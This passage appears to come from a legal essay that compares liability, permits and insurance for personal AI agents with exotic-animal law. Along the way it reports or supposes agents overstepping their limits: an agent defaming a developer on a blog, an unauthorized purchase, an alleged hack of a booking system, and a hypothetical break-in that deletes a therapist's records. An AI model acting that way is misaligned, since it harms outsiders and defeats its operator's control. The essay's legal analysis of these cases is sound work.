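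Strict liability for all of this would also be inconsistent with the rest of tort law. The workmen who cut the steelworks' cable were careless and still didn't have to pay for the four lost batches, so it would be strange to make a careful hobbyist pay for losses of that kind. Britain's existing strict liability for defective products has similar limits. According to A&O Shearman, it covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and generally doesn't apply to software on its own.

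This is a good argument against covering every financial loss, but not against covering some. English livestock law already covers some. Under section 4 of the *Animals Act 1971*, if a neighbor's cattle stray onto your land, he must pay your reasonable expenses for keeping them until he can take them back and for finding out whose they are, even if they haven't damaged anything. The amount stays manageable because only the person who had to deal with the animals can claim, and only for reasonable costs.

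A statute for agents could follow this model by making operators strictly liable for money their agents take and for the reasonable cost of restoring files, removing false posts and tracing the operator. The supplier would recover its $4,000, while the restaurants would have to rely on their contracts or insurance. Covering the cost of tracing could matter a good deal to people like Shambaugh, who had no practical way to find out who was running the agent.

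Damage to reputation is harder to include. Its size depends on how many people read an accusation and believe it, which may have little to do with what the operator did. In the United States, a statute also can't override the constitutional rule against liability without fault for defamation. Congress or a state could make MJ Rathbun's operator pay for the search and the cleanup, but Shambaugh would probably still have to prove fault to recover for the harm to his reputation.

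## Exotic-pet permits and insurance as a model for agents

Making operators liable for more kinds of harm doesn't help a victim if the operator can't be found or can't pay. Victims of dangerous animals face the same two problems, which many governments address by requiring owners to get a permit and meet its conditions. A court can act only after a tiger has mauled someone, but a permit office can refuse permission in advance, or record who keeps the tiger and require insurance.

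### An operator with $20,000

Suppose an operator has $20,000 and runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a year. The expected harm is $10,000. But a court can't collect more than she has, so she expects to pay only 1% of $20,000, or $200, a gap known as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose also that she could halve the risk by spending $1,000 on tighter controls, which would prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the controls would save her only $100, so she wouldn't pay for them. Under negligence, they would save her the whole $200, because a careful operator owes nothing, but that is still far less than $1,000, so the choice between the two rules hardly affects someone this poor.

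Compulsory insurance would change her decision if the insurer could see whether she used the controls. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, $1 million of cover would cost her $10,000 a year without the controls and $5,000 with them, so she would pay for the controls. If the agent were worth only $3,000 a year to her, she would switch it off, which is the right result for an agent that costs society $6,000 even when she is careful. If the insurer couldn't see the controls, it would charge the same price either way and she wouldn't use them, but it would still pay the victim.

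### Three permit laws

In October 2011, the owner of a private menagerie near Zanesville, Ohio, opened the cages and then killed himself. Police shot nearly 50 of the animals, including 18 tigers and 17 lions, according to Undark's *Are 20,000 Big Cats Caged in the U.S.?* (2024). The threat of a lawsuit was unlikely to deter him. Ohio passed a permit law the next year (text in Animal Legal & Historical Center, *Dangerous Wild Animals and Restricted Snakes*, 2012).

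In Britain, local councils administer the *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*. In 2022 the US Congress passed the *Big Cat Public Safety Act*, which is mostly a ban. It lets private owners keep the big cats they already had but not replace them.

| | Britain | Ohio | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals covered | A long list, from tigers to widow spiders | Big cats, bears, elephants, wolves, crocodiles, most monkeys and some snakes | Eight species of big cat and their hybrids |
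| New private keepers | Yes, with a license | Yes for snakes; otherwise mainly by inheritance | No |
| Insurance | Compulsory, but with no fixed amount | $200,000 to $1 million per incident for most animals, or a bond | Not required |
| Identification | License names the keeper, species, number and premises | Microchip and state database | One-time registration of each cat |
| Inspection | By a vet before licensing; officials may enter later at reasonable times | With the owner's consent or a warrant | No program of its own |
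| Main exemptions | Licensed zoos and pet shops, laboratories | Accredited zoos, circuses, sanctuaries, laboratories | Licensed exhibitors, sanctuaries, state universities, vets |
| Penalties | Fine, disqualification, seizure of the animal | Misdemeanor, then felony for most repeat offenses; seizure | Up to $20,000, five years in prison or both; forfeiture |

Before a British council licenses someone to keep a dangerous wild animal, it must be satisfied that the applicant is suitable, that the animal can't escape and that the license isn't against the public interest. The animals that now need a license include camels, which the Court of Appeal classed as domestic in 1940. Only the people named in the license may keep the animal, and they may move it only as the license allows. A license holder who breaks a condition has a defense if he proves that he took all reasonable precautions. So a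 careful keeper may be innocent under the licensing law and still have to pay anyone the animal injures under the *Animals Act 1971*.

Ohio requires more of its keepers. Applicants for the usual permit must pass a criminal records check, and must either have two years' experience with the species or pass a written exam. They must normally have at least an acre of land and sterilize their male animals. They must also give the sheriff and the local police and fire chiefs an escape plan. If an animal escapes, they must report it immediately and pay for its capture. The exemptions include spider monkeys trained to help disabled people, and some sports mascots if the school has $1 million of insurance. Lemurs aren't on the dangerous list, but their owners still have to register them.

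Under the federal law, private owners had until June 18, 2023 to register their cats. They must report a cat's death or move within ten days, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the register. The agency put the registration form online only two months before the deadline and published its interim rule (2023) six days before.

### How well the permits work

Supporters of the federal law said that private owners in the United States kept about 20,000 big cats, but owners registered roughly 100. Undark found that almost nobody in the debate still defends the larger figure. Bill Nimmo of Tigers in America, who supported the law, no longer does. The PETA Foundation, an animal-rights group, puts the total in captivity at about 3,200, nearly all in roadside zoos, traveling shows and accredited facilities, many of which didn't have to register.

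The original estimate was probably far too high, though some owners may be hiding their cats. The attorney Carney Anne Nasser compared the register to asking unidentified sex offenders to come forward voluntarily. A legislature that used OpenClaw's download figures to estimate the number of operators could also overestimate it.

Nimmo's group estimates that the number of facilities with big cats fell from 502 to 305 between 2011 and 2024. The federal law can explain little of that decline, because it was in force for less than two years of the period.

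In Britain, the charity Born Free, which campaigns against keeping wild animals as pets, collects councils' figures on licensed animals. In *50 years on* (2026), it counted more than 2,200, including over 500 venomous snakes and 166 wild cats. Vet Times (2026) reports that 154 private addresses had licenses or had applied for them. *Council data prompts call for review of Dangerous Wild Animals Act* (Lepone, 2026) reports that 237 of the 350 councils counted had no licensed animals. Most councils therefore get little practice at judging whether a dangerous animal's enclosure is safe.

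Born Free's 2023 survey had found over 2,700 animals and 187 private addresses. The fall since then may mean that fewer people keep such animals or that fewer keepers get a license. Some councils also reported the maximum number of animals a license allowed instead of the number kept.

Unlicensed animals are much harder to count. Ros Clubb of the RSPCA, an animal-welfare charity, told Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee how she estimated the number of pet primates. She started with the 339 that councils had licensed in 2012, then added a third for squirrel monkeys and tamarins to reach 451. Owners of those species no longer had to tell anyone about them after the government took them off the licensing list in 2007.

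Enforcement is also hard to measure. In 2000 a minister told Parliament that the government held no central record of prosecutions under the 1976 Act (Hansard). Greenwood, Cusdin and Radford sent a questionnaire to all 410 local authorities in England and Wales for their official review, *Effectiveness Study of the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*. In Texas, authorities have made some arrests under the US federal law, according to Undark.

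None of these figures shows whether permits prevent injuries. To find out, we would have to compare attacks per animal before and after each law, and nobody knows how many animals there were before. Even if attacks fell, the cause might be people giving up their animals rather than building better cages. Legislators who want to know whether agent permits work should start counting agents and incidents before the permits are introduced.

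### From cages to accounts

Stone and Stone would license almost everyone who handles a high-risk robot. The inventor and the manufacturer would each need a license, and each design would need approval before sale. Owners would have to show that they could control the robot and pay for any damage. Each robot would carry a tag, like a car's license plate, and might have to pass regular inspections.

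They have physical machines in mind, but most of the conditions have a rough equivalent for a personal agent:

| Condition for an animal | Equivalent for an agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a listed species | It has a listed kind of system access, such as payments | Access can change in a minute |
| The license names the keeper and premises | The permit names the operator, accounts and server | The agent can move to another server |
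| The license limits the number of animals | The permit limits the number of copies | Copies cost almost nothing |
| It lives in a secure cage | It runs in isolation, with spending limits and approval steps | Isolation doesn't protect outsiders |
| It has a microchip | It signs its messages with an identifier | The operator can leave the identifier off |
| The keeper has an escape plan | The operator has a way to stop the agent | Copies may keep running |
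| A vet inspects the premises | An expert checks the settings and logs | The logs contain private messages |

To give an agent an identifier, a registrar could check the operator's identity and issue a number with a matching digital key. The agent's software would use the key to sign each message it sends, and a website could check the signature without learning the operator's name. If the agent harmed someone, the victim would take the number to court, and the court would order the registrar to disclose the name.

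This would have saved Shambaugh from depending on the operator to come forward, but only if MJ Rathbun had carried an identifier. Ohio makes it a crime to remove an animal's microchip, but an agent's operator can avoid identification by leaving out a line of code, and a website can't easily tell an unsigned agent from a person. Identifiers would therefore work best where a company already checks who its customers are, as banks do. A code-hosting site could also give signed agents more privileges than anonymous accounts. Someone who stole an operator's signing key could make that innocent operator look responsible, so operators would need a quick way to cancel a stolen key.

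An agent's limits, like an animal's cage, should be outside it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making a purchase. A payment card with a $25 limit would have stopped the purchase whatever the agent did. A permit could require limits like this, which the bank or the email service would enforce.

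It could also allow only add-ons that somebody has checked. Li reports that by February 2026, reviewers had found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, and that these had compromised over 9,000 installations.

For the off switch, Stone and Stone suggest that a regulator tell the owner to give the robot an instruction. If the robot doesn't carry it out in time, the owner has failed to show that he controls it. This test is less convincing for software, because one copy may obey while another keeps running somewhere else. A better test would be to let the agent's access to accounts expire every week unless the operator renews it. That would also stop copies that relied on the same accounts, and most agents whose operators had forgotten them. Summer Yue would have needed something faster, such as a button on her phone that cut off the agent's access to her inbox.

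Strict rules about who may handle an agent could make it harder to get help in an emergency. The federal big cat law limits who may touch the animals. One critic told Undark that nobody knew whether a dentist could legally treat a big cat's teeth. Another said zoos might need a lot of paperwork before helping each other move animals after a hurricane. Rules for agents should let an operator in trouble call in anyone who can help.

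### Will anyone insure an agent?

A government can't sensibly require insurance that nobody sells, and Li reports that insurers still don't know how to price this risk. Some have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in businesses' general liability policies in January 2026. However, insurers at Lloyd's of London back policies that a company called Armilla began offering in 2025 for losses that arise when a business's AI tools fail.

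Both developments concern businesses, whereas a hobbyist is more likely to depend on home insurance. A standard American homeowner's policy covers liability for bodily injury and damage to tangible property, so it might pay if an agent closed a garage door on a neighbor. It generally wouldn't pay for a mistaken sponsorship deal, and it covers defamation only if the owner has bought an extension. The wild-animal rule has much the same gaps.

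The required cover can also be too small. Ohio requires $200,000 of cover from someone with up to five dangerous animals. If the agent in the earlier example caused its $1 million of harm, $200,000 of insurance and the operator's own $20,000 would leave the victim $780,000 short. A bond wouldn't necessarily be easier to get than insurance. The company that issues it pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the operator, so it has good reason to refuse an operator with few assets.

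Agents are also harder to insure than tigers because thousands of them can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators for $200,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $2 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500. But if the agents all use the same model, the 1% might be the chance of a bad update that makes them all fail. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but in a year with a bad update the insurer owes $200 million.

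An insurer could limit this risk by covering agents that use different models, or by capping what it pays for any one faulty update. A cap would protect the insurer but leave victims of a widespread failure unpaid.

Permits could make underwriting easier by requiring operators to keep logs and report incidents, which would give insurers better data to set prices. It might make sense to require logs first and add compulsory insurance once insurers can price it.

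### Does anyone have to register an agent now?

The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, doesn't require people to insure or register an agent they run for themselves. It sets up a database of high-risk systems, but the duty to register falls on the companies that supply them and the public bodies that use them. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the Act's duties for users. Stone and Stone point out that someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the supplier's duties, but an agent that sorts its owner's email probably isn't high-risk. A state or city may already require hobbyists to register or insure their agents, but that would be unusual because AI laws have mostly regulated developers and businesses.

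American exotic-animal owners have had little success challenging permit laws. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected seven owners' claim that Ohio's law violated their rights to free speech and association (Insurance Journal, 2014). In Nevada, a county granted a couple permits to keep what they called emotional support tigers at home, with conditions that included a limit of ten tigers. A federal court found no constitutional right to own exotic animals without regulation, and held that the conditions hadn't reduced the value of the couple's property enough to entitle them to compensation (JURIST, *Nevada federal court upholds county exotic animal permits*, 2023).

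Operators might have more success challenging a permit law than exotic-pet owners did. The appeals court that upheld Ohio's law held in an earlier case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Judges are also very suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before publishing. A permit for agents that make payments would be much easier to defend than one for agents that write blogs, but MJ Rathbun used a blog to attack Shambaugh.

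### Copies, borders and old lists

The animal laws assume that a keeper has a fixed number of animals in a fixed place. Neither assumption holds for software. An operator can copy an agent in seconds, and if each copy needed its own permit, a busy agent that started helpers for every task might need dozens of permits a day. Registering the operator would be simpler. Ohio already issues one permit to each keeper, however many animals he has, though each animal still needs a microchip. American hobbyists who fly drones pay $5 for one registration that covers all their drones.

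Borders are a bigger problem. Ohio lets a visitor bring a caged tiger through the state for up to 48 hours, but an operator in Ohio can rent a server in Singapore and harm someone in Germany without anyone crossing a border. Each country could regulate the operators who live there, but that wouldn't protect its citizens from operators elsewhere. A country could also put duties on the banks and websites that agents use, which are easier to find than the operators. A victim would still have little protection if the agent used only services in countries without such rules.

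Inspection works fairly well for a cage because the cage will probably be the same a week later, but an operator can change an agent's permissions right after passing an inspection. There would also be far too many agents to inspect. According to Li, over 2.8 million agents had registered on the Moltbook forum by early March 2026. If an inspector could check 1,000 agents a year, annual inspections for that forum alone would require over 2,800 inspectors.

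Even lists of animals are hard to keep up to date. In Britain, a minister can change the list by order, though either house of Parliament can cancel the change. In Ohio, the state legislature has to approve any addition. Britain's list also has to cover crossbreeds. Owners need a license for the offspring of a domestic cat and a serval, a spotted African cat, but not for the kittens that hybrid has with another domestic cat. Ohio exempts serval hybrids of every generation.

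A list of dangerous models would have the same problem, because a legislature would have to decide how much retraining produces a different model. A list of kinds of system access would last much longer, because letting an agent send money to strangers, for example, will still be risky when today's models are obsolete.

Owners also switch to species the law doesn't cover. A bill before Congress in 2026 would remove snow leopards and clouded leopards from the federal law and exempt some dealers. Amundson and Block (2026), who lead a group that campaigned for the law, predict that businesses would then sell public encounters with those two species. They say the industry already relies more on small wild cats, which the law doesn't cover. They oppose the bill, but their prediction is plausible. Similarly, if a law required permits for agents that make payments, some operators would avoid needing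 one by having the agent prepare each payment and clicking "approve" themselves without reading it.

### Privacy and the burden on hobbyists

Inspecting a personal agent would reveal more about its owner's private life than inspecting a tiger's cage does, because the inspector may see years of email, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Britain's rule that officials may enter at any reasonable time would therefore be too intrusive. Ohio's rule, which requires the owner's consent or a warrant based on probable cause, is better. A regulator could also ask only for a list of the agent's permissions and spending limits, which would usually be enough, and leave the messages for a court to examine if someone got hurt.

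Attackers would target the register. Li reports that shortly after Moltbook opened, security researchers found a badly configured database that exposed 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Anyone who got into the database could also rewrite the posts that agents were reading. A government register should store names separately from identifiers and shouldn't hold any agent's keys.

Permit fees may also be a bigger deterrent to running an agent than to keeping a wild animal. Ohio's permits for dangerous wild animals start at $250 a year, and one English council charges £484 plus vet's fees, according to BCP Council's *Dangerous wild animal licence*. Someone who keeps a tiger already spends a great deal on meat, whereas OpenClaw is free and many people run it out of curiosity.

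A $250 permit is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $250 of harm. It would have to reduce the risk by just 2.5% for the agent with $10,000 of expected harm, but it could never be worthwhile for an agent that reads its owner's calendar and is expected to do $5 of harm a year. High fees would also keep out students and volunteers, some of whom find and fix the faults in these programs.

Tiered requirements would therefore make sense, like Ohio's for lemurs and tigers. An agent that can't affect outsiders would need no permit. Operators of agents that contact strangers or publish without approval would register once, for a few dollars. Only agents that can move large sums or control dangerous equipment would need insurance and outside checks. MJ Rathbun would belong in the middle group, though its operator, who took care to stay anonymous, might well not have registered.

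A legislature could encourage people to register by offering them something in return. Haykel discusses giving companies immunity from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Animal permits don't offer that kind of exchange. A federal court rejected a Texas roadside zoo's argument that the big cat law had removed Endangered Species Act protection from its lions and tigers, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Court Allows Lawsuit Against Texas Roadside Zoo to Proceed*.

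Full immunity would leave victims with nothing. A milder offer would apply negligence to registered operators with enough insurance and strict liability to everyone else. Careful hobbyists would have a good reason to register, and their victims would have someone to sue and money to collect. But victims of registered operators would again have to prove carelessness. The offer also wouldn't attract the people for whom the permit is most needed, those who have no money or don't expect anyone to find them. To reach them, the law would have to rely on banks, hosting companies and websites to refuse unregistered agents.

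## Other legal rules that could govern the same harm

People harmed by a personal AI agent have to rely on ordinary tort law until a legislature sets up permits for such agents. No court or legislature appears to have applied the wild-animal rule to AI, though courts have had little chance to, because very few AI liability cases had reached them as of July 2026, according to Whittaker. Several other rules could cover the same harm, and some are already law.

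To compare these rules, suppose Nora asks her agent to get her an appointment with Ben, a physiotherapist who works alone and has no free slots. The agent gets into Ben's booking site through a flaw. While making room for Nora, it deletes a year of his business records, which cost $8,000 to re-create. Nora has been careful. Her agent runs in isolation and needs her approval before sending messages or spending money. She reads its logs every week and has never seen it do anything like this.

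Something similar may already have happened. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

### The law in late 2026

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), private individuals and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, defendants might otherwise have argued that the AI's independence broke the chain of causation between them and the harm. Danaher used the comparison with animals to answer that kind of argument, but the comparison is no longer needed for that purpose in California.

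The law doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Its text, reprinted in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets defendants offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. If Ben sued Nora for negligence in California, he would still have to prove that she was careless. She couldn't argue that her agent had acted on its own, but she could argue that nobody would have foreseen what it did. A jury may find it hard to tell those arguments apart.

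England has no such statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. Its statement doesn't bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The Taskforce sees little room for strict liability. According to A&O Shearman's summary, it thinks people who develop or operate AI are generally not liable to those they have no contract with, unless they were negligent or deliberately at fault. The main exception is Britain's law on defective products, which generally doesn't cover standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, announced in July 2025 that it would review this.

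A hospital can be liable for a faulty AI tool even if it took every reasonable step, because it can't pass its duty to keep patients safe on to the tool's developer. Nora owes no such duty to a stranger. According to the Taskforce, if Nora hadn't kept her logs, a court could draw inferences against her or treat Ben's evidence more generously, which is a mild version of presuming she was careless.

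The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

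The directive also covers lost data, but only data that people don't use professionally. Ben could claim for family photos but not for his business records. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it doesn't make hobbyists liable for simply running an agent. The EU dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness had led to an AI system's output.

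### Bills that target developers

Some American legislators have proposed strict liability for AI, but for developers rather than operators. Under Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a developer would have to pay for an injury, however careful it had been, if two conditions were met:

- The AI did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done it.
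- The user, and anyone who had modified the system, neither intended this nor caused it by carelessness.

The bill would help people in Ben's position. The victim of a careful user probably can't recover damages from the user and will find it hard to prove that the developer was negligent, as What's Up Newp explained when reporting on an earlier version. Ben would need to show that Nora was careful to win against the developer under the bill, and that she was careless to win against her for negligence, so if he sued both, he would have a good chance of beating one of them. The bill wouldn't help Shambaugh, because it excludes defamation.

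The proposed liability is not fully strict, because the developer has a defense if its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. In Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), this was a defense only to strict liability, but the 2026 bill makes it a defense to every kind of liability. A company that trained a model carelessly could therefore defeat an ordinary negligence claim if the model behaved as well as a careful person.

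The bill's definition of a developer also includes someone who retrains an existing model, so a hobbyist who does this at home might become strictly liable, even though the bill seems to be about large companies.

In March 2026, a committee recommended holding the Rhode Island bill for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Gilrein (2026), testifying for the industry group TechNet, objected that legislatures usually reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous activities. A New York bill that was in committee in January 2026 would make developers of models that cost over $100 million strictly liable for injuries to non-users, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

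An Illinois bill would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits over disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The harms the bill covers, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, are far larger than any that a personal agent is known to have caused.

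### Rules aimed at the operator

The law could keep negligence as the basis for liability but make it easier for victims to prove. Omri Rachum-Twaig proposed a version of this for robots in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020). The law would set out specific duties, such as monitoring the robot, fitting an emergency brake and installing security patches. A court would presume that anyone who breached these duties was negligent, and anyone who met them would have some protection from liability.

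Such a list would tell hobbyists what reasonable care requires. But people would have little reason to take precautions that weren't on the list, and the list would soon be out of date. Ben would probably lose to Nora under this rule, because she watched her agent and limited what it could do.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also favors adjusting existing law, arguing that AI is less disruptive than many scholars assume. Courts already decide medical cases in which nobody knows whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, and Herbosch thinks they could handle uncertainty about AI similarly. The strongest argument for this approach is that judges can start using it now and raise the standard of care as people learn more about agents. The approach's main weakness is that it still gives a careful operator no reason to run the agent less often.

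Lior would make the human behind an AI system liable in the way an employer is. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit on the job, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company was liable after its driver blocked a rival's bus, even though it had told its drivers not to block rival buses.

This rule suits Ben's case well. A human assistant who broke into a booking site to get his boss an appointment would have committed a tort, probably in the course of his job. Nora would have to pay even though she took precautions. The best argument for the rule is that people who benefit from giving work to others should bear the cost when it goes wrong.

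English courts can't currently apply vicarious liability to an AI agent. The rule makes employers liable for wrongs committed by another legal person, and the Taskforce points out that AI isn't one. A legislature could solve this by making liability depend on whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, as the Rhode Island bill does.

Pearson objects in *Whodunit?* that a user has much less control over an AI model than an employer has over an employee, and often less than the company that made the model has. This objection is more persuasive for a chatbot than for Nora's agent, since she chose its tools and could have told it not to log in anywhere.

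### Rules aimed at the developer

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes. American law distinguishes defects in manufacturing from defects in design. If a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, the maker is liable even if it took every possible precaution. If a bottle breaks because the maker designed it with thin glass, the victim usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

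The distinction matters when every copy of a model behaves the same way. Ben would probably have to show that the developer could reasonably have built a model that doesn't break into websites. He could point to rival models that stop in the same situation, much as one of Anthropic's models did when it saw signs that its targets were real. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Ben would then have to show that the data was inadequate and had caused the break-in, but not that a better design was possible.

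The best argument for product liability is that developers can fix a fault in thousands of agents at once. But it isn't clear that American courts would treat an AI model as a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would settle the question for the most advanced models. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole amount from any of the parties responsible. This would help victims when the operator is also at fault but has no money.

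The OpenClaw project would be hard to sue because it gives its software away. In England, Ben could try negligence. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks application developers are more likely to owe a duty of care if they have already issued updates to deal with risks. It cites a case in which the Court of Appeal thought that developers of open-source cryptocurrency software might owe duties to its users because they controlled the updates. This could lead developers to stop issuing safety updates. A&O Shearman thinks other pressures probably outweigh this risk, because not fixing a known fault may itself be negligent and makes a lawsuit more likely.

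The law on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, goes further because the victim doesn't have to prove a defect. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) imposes strict liability for physical harm from an activity that is not in common use and that creates a highly significant risk of such harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI systems meets this test, and compares it to using dynamite and keeping pet tigers. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every accepted practice and still create a large risk. Weil also makes Shavell's point that courts applying negligence law rarely consider whether someone should have undertaken an activity at all.

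Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Under the older Restatement, courts weigh an activity's value to the community. Section 20 doesn't list this as a condition, but judges may still be reluctant to apply the same strict liability to a popular product as to dynamite.

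Weil's argument doesn't extend easily to Nora. She didn't train the model, her agent harmed only records, and running an agent may soon be too common to count as abnormally dangerous. Ben would probably lose a section 20 claim against either Nora or the developer, unless a court treated deleted files as physical harm and thought the risk of such harm great enough.

Weil also wants developers to pay extra damages when a small accident shows that they risked a disaster too large to insure. This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. With 1,000 near misses per disaster, the extra damages can account for a disaster 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable one, but with ten, only ten times as large.

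The same arithmetic applies to a hobbyist. If an uninsured operator has $20,000, a $1 million accident is 50 times what she can pay. There would have to be at least 50 near misses for every such accident, and each near miss would have to cost her the full $20,000. Few people would think that fair to someone who had been careful.

### Rules that depend on what the user did

Yao would decide who pays by reading the agent's log. A court would look at the step that did the harm and ask four questions:

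1. Had the user set a goal?
2. Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as affecting an outsider, without asking first?

Nora set her agent a goal, and the agent broke into a website to reach it. She hadn't allowed break-ins, and the agent didn't ask her. Yao would compare the agent to an independent contractor who chooses a bad method. Clients aren't usually liable for a contractor's wrongs, so liability would pass to the developer or whoever else had let the agent do such things without confirmation.

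If the agent had abandoned the appointment and pursued its own aim, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for leaving one's work to do something else. Nora would again owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable.

The best feature of this approach is its focus on the moment when the agent departed from what its user wanted. Missing logs also count as evidence against whoever was in charge of keeping them, but with a program like OpenClaw, that may be Nora. She also chose the agent's tools, so a court might decide that she should have added a confirmation step.

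Treating agents like contractors could also reward careless supervision, because the less a client controls how the work is done, the less likely she is to be liable for it. Yao partly addresses this by reducing protection for users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority. American law also makes clients liable for some inherently dangerous work done by contractors. To decide whether an agent's work is inherently dangerous, a court would have to answer much the same question as under the wild-animal rule.

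Pearson would protect users even when they are careless. Under this "negligence shield", a user wouldn't be liable for a tort by an AI unless he had been reckless, meaning that the danger crossed his mind and he ignored it. The company that developed or marketed the AI would pay instead. The shield would fall away, leaving the user open to a negligence claim, in three situations:

- He has expertise in AI.
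- The same model has done something similar under his supervision before.
- He deliberately used an AI that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

Pearson imagines a grandparent who runs a small blog and unknowingly publishes a scandalous story that an AI made up. People like this can't judge what a model might do, and fear of lawsuits might stop them from using AI. The developer knows more and can fix the fault for everyone.

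Many people who run OpenClaw know much more than that grandparent. Pearson also suggests that a company could remove the shield by requiring users to take a tutorial at sign-up. Every company would then have a reason to require one, and most new users might lose the shield on their first day.

The shield would make no difference to Nora, who was careful and so wouldn't be liable for negligence anyway. But it might have protected a careless operator like MJ Rathbun's, if the danger had never occurred to them. The shield would therefore reward people for not thinking about what their agents might do.

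### Who pays for Ben's records?

The table applies each rule to Ben's $8,000 loss. Some of the rules are only proposals, and the results for both animal rules depend on the law treating deleted files as damaged property.

| Rule | Who pays Ben? | What must someone prove? | What does the rule encourage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Nobody, unless the developer was careless | Ben must prove carelessness | Precautions that a court can check |
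| Presumed negligence | Probably nobody | Nora must prove that she was careful | Keeping logs and following the list of duties |
| Employer-style liability | Nora | Ben must prove that a human assistant would have committed a tort on the job | Limiting the agent's tasks and running it less |
| Product liability | Possibly the developer in the US; nobody under current English or EU rules | Ben must prove a defect | Safer models and software |
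| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably nobody | Ben must prove physical harm from a highly dangerous and uncommon activity | Doing less of the dangerous activity |
| Yao's approach | The developer, or Nora if she should have added a confirmation step | The log must show where the agent departed from its instructions | Confirmation steps and complete logs |
| Pearson's shield | Probably the developer | Ben must prove that the AI committed a tort | Safer models, but less careful users |
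| Rhode Island General Assembly's 2026 bill | The developer | Ben must prove that a human would have committed a tort and that Nora was not at fault | Models that behave at least as well as careful people |
| Wild-animal rule | Nora, if a court classes her agent as wild | Ben must prove that her agent did the harm | Taking care and running the agent less |
| Scienter rule | Nobody the first time; Nora if it happens again | Ben must prove that Nora knew of the tendency | Dealing with a fault once it is known, but perhaps not looking for one |

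Only employer-style liability and the wild-animal rule clearly make a careful operator pay for a first incident. The wild-animal rule goes further because it applies even when the agent's act wouldn't be a tort if a human did it. It also avoids the Taskforce's objection to employer-style liability, since animals, like AI agents, aren't legal persons.

The difference affects how often people run their agents. In the earlier example, a careful run cost $1 in precautions and still caused $4 of expected harm to strangers. Suppose Nora's runs are the same, and that $3 of the harm comes from acts that would be torts if a human did them and $1 from blameless accidents. Under employer-style liability, a run costs her $4 ($1 for precautions and $3 for the torts), so she will run the agent for a job worth $4.50 even though the run costs society $5. Under the wild-animal rule, a run costs her the full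 $5, so she won't run the agent for that job.

The wild-animal rule adds much less to the law on abnormally dangerous activities. Both impose strict liability for physical harm from unusual dangers. Someone injured by a tiger can rely on earlier rulings that tigers are wild animals. There are no such rulings about AI agents, and the first plaintiff to seek one would need much the same evidence under either rule.

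The scienter rule differs most clearly from negligence after a first incident. If Ben complained and Nora then told her agent not to break into websites, that instruction might protect her from a second victim's negligence claim. It would be no defense under an extended scienter rule, just as Dana's instruction to be polite would be no defense.

Like the rule for dogs, Pearson's second exception depends on earlier trouble. Knowing of the danger makes a dog's owner strictly liable, but under Pearson's exception it only lowers the threshold for a user's liability from recklessness to negligence.

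The English rule that an animal's last keeper stays liable would also matter if Nora abandoned her agent, because under employer-style liability she could argue that the agent's job had ended.

When an operator has been as careless as MJ Rathbun's, the animal rules mostly repeat what negligence law already provides.
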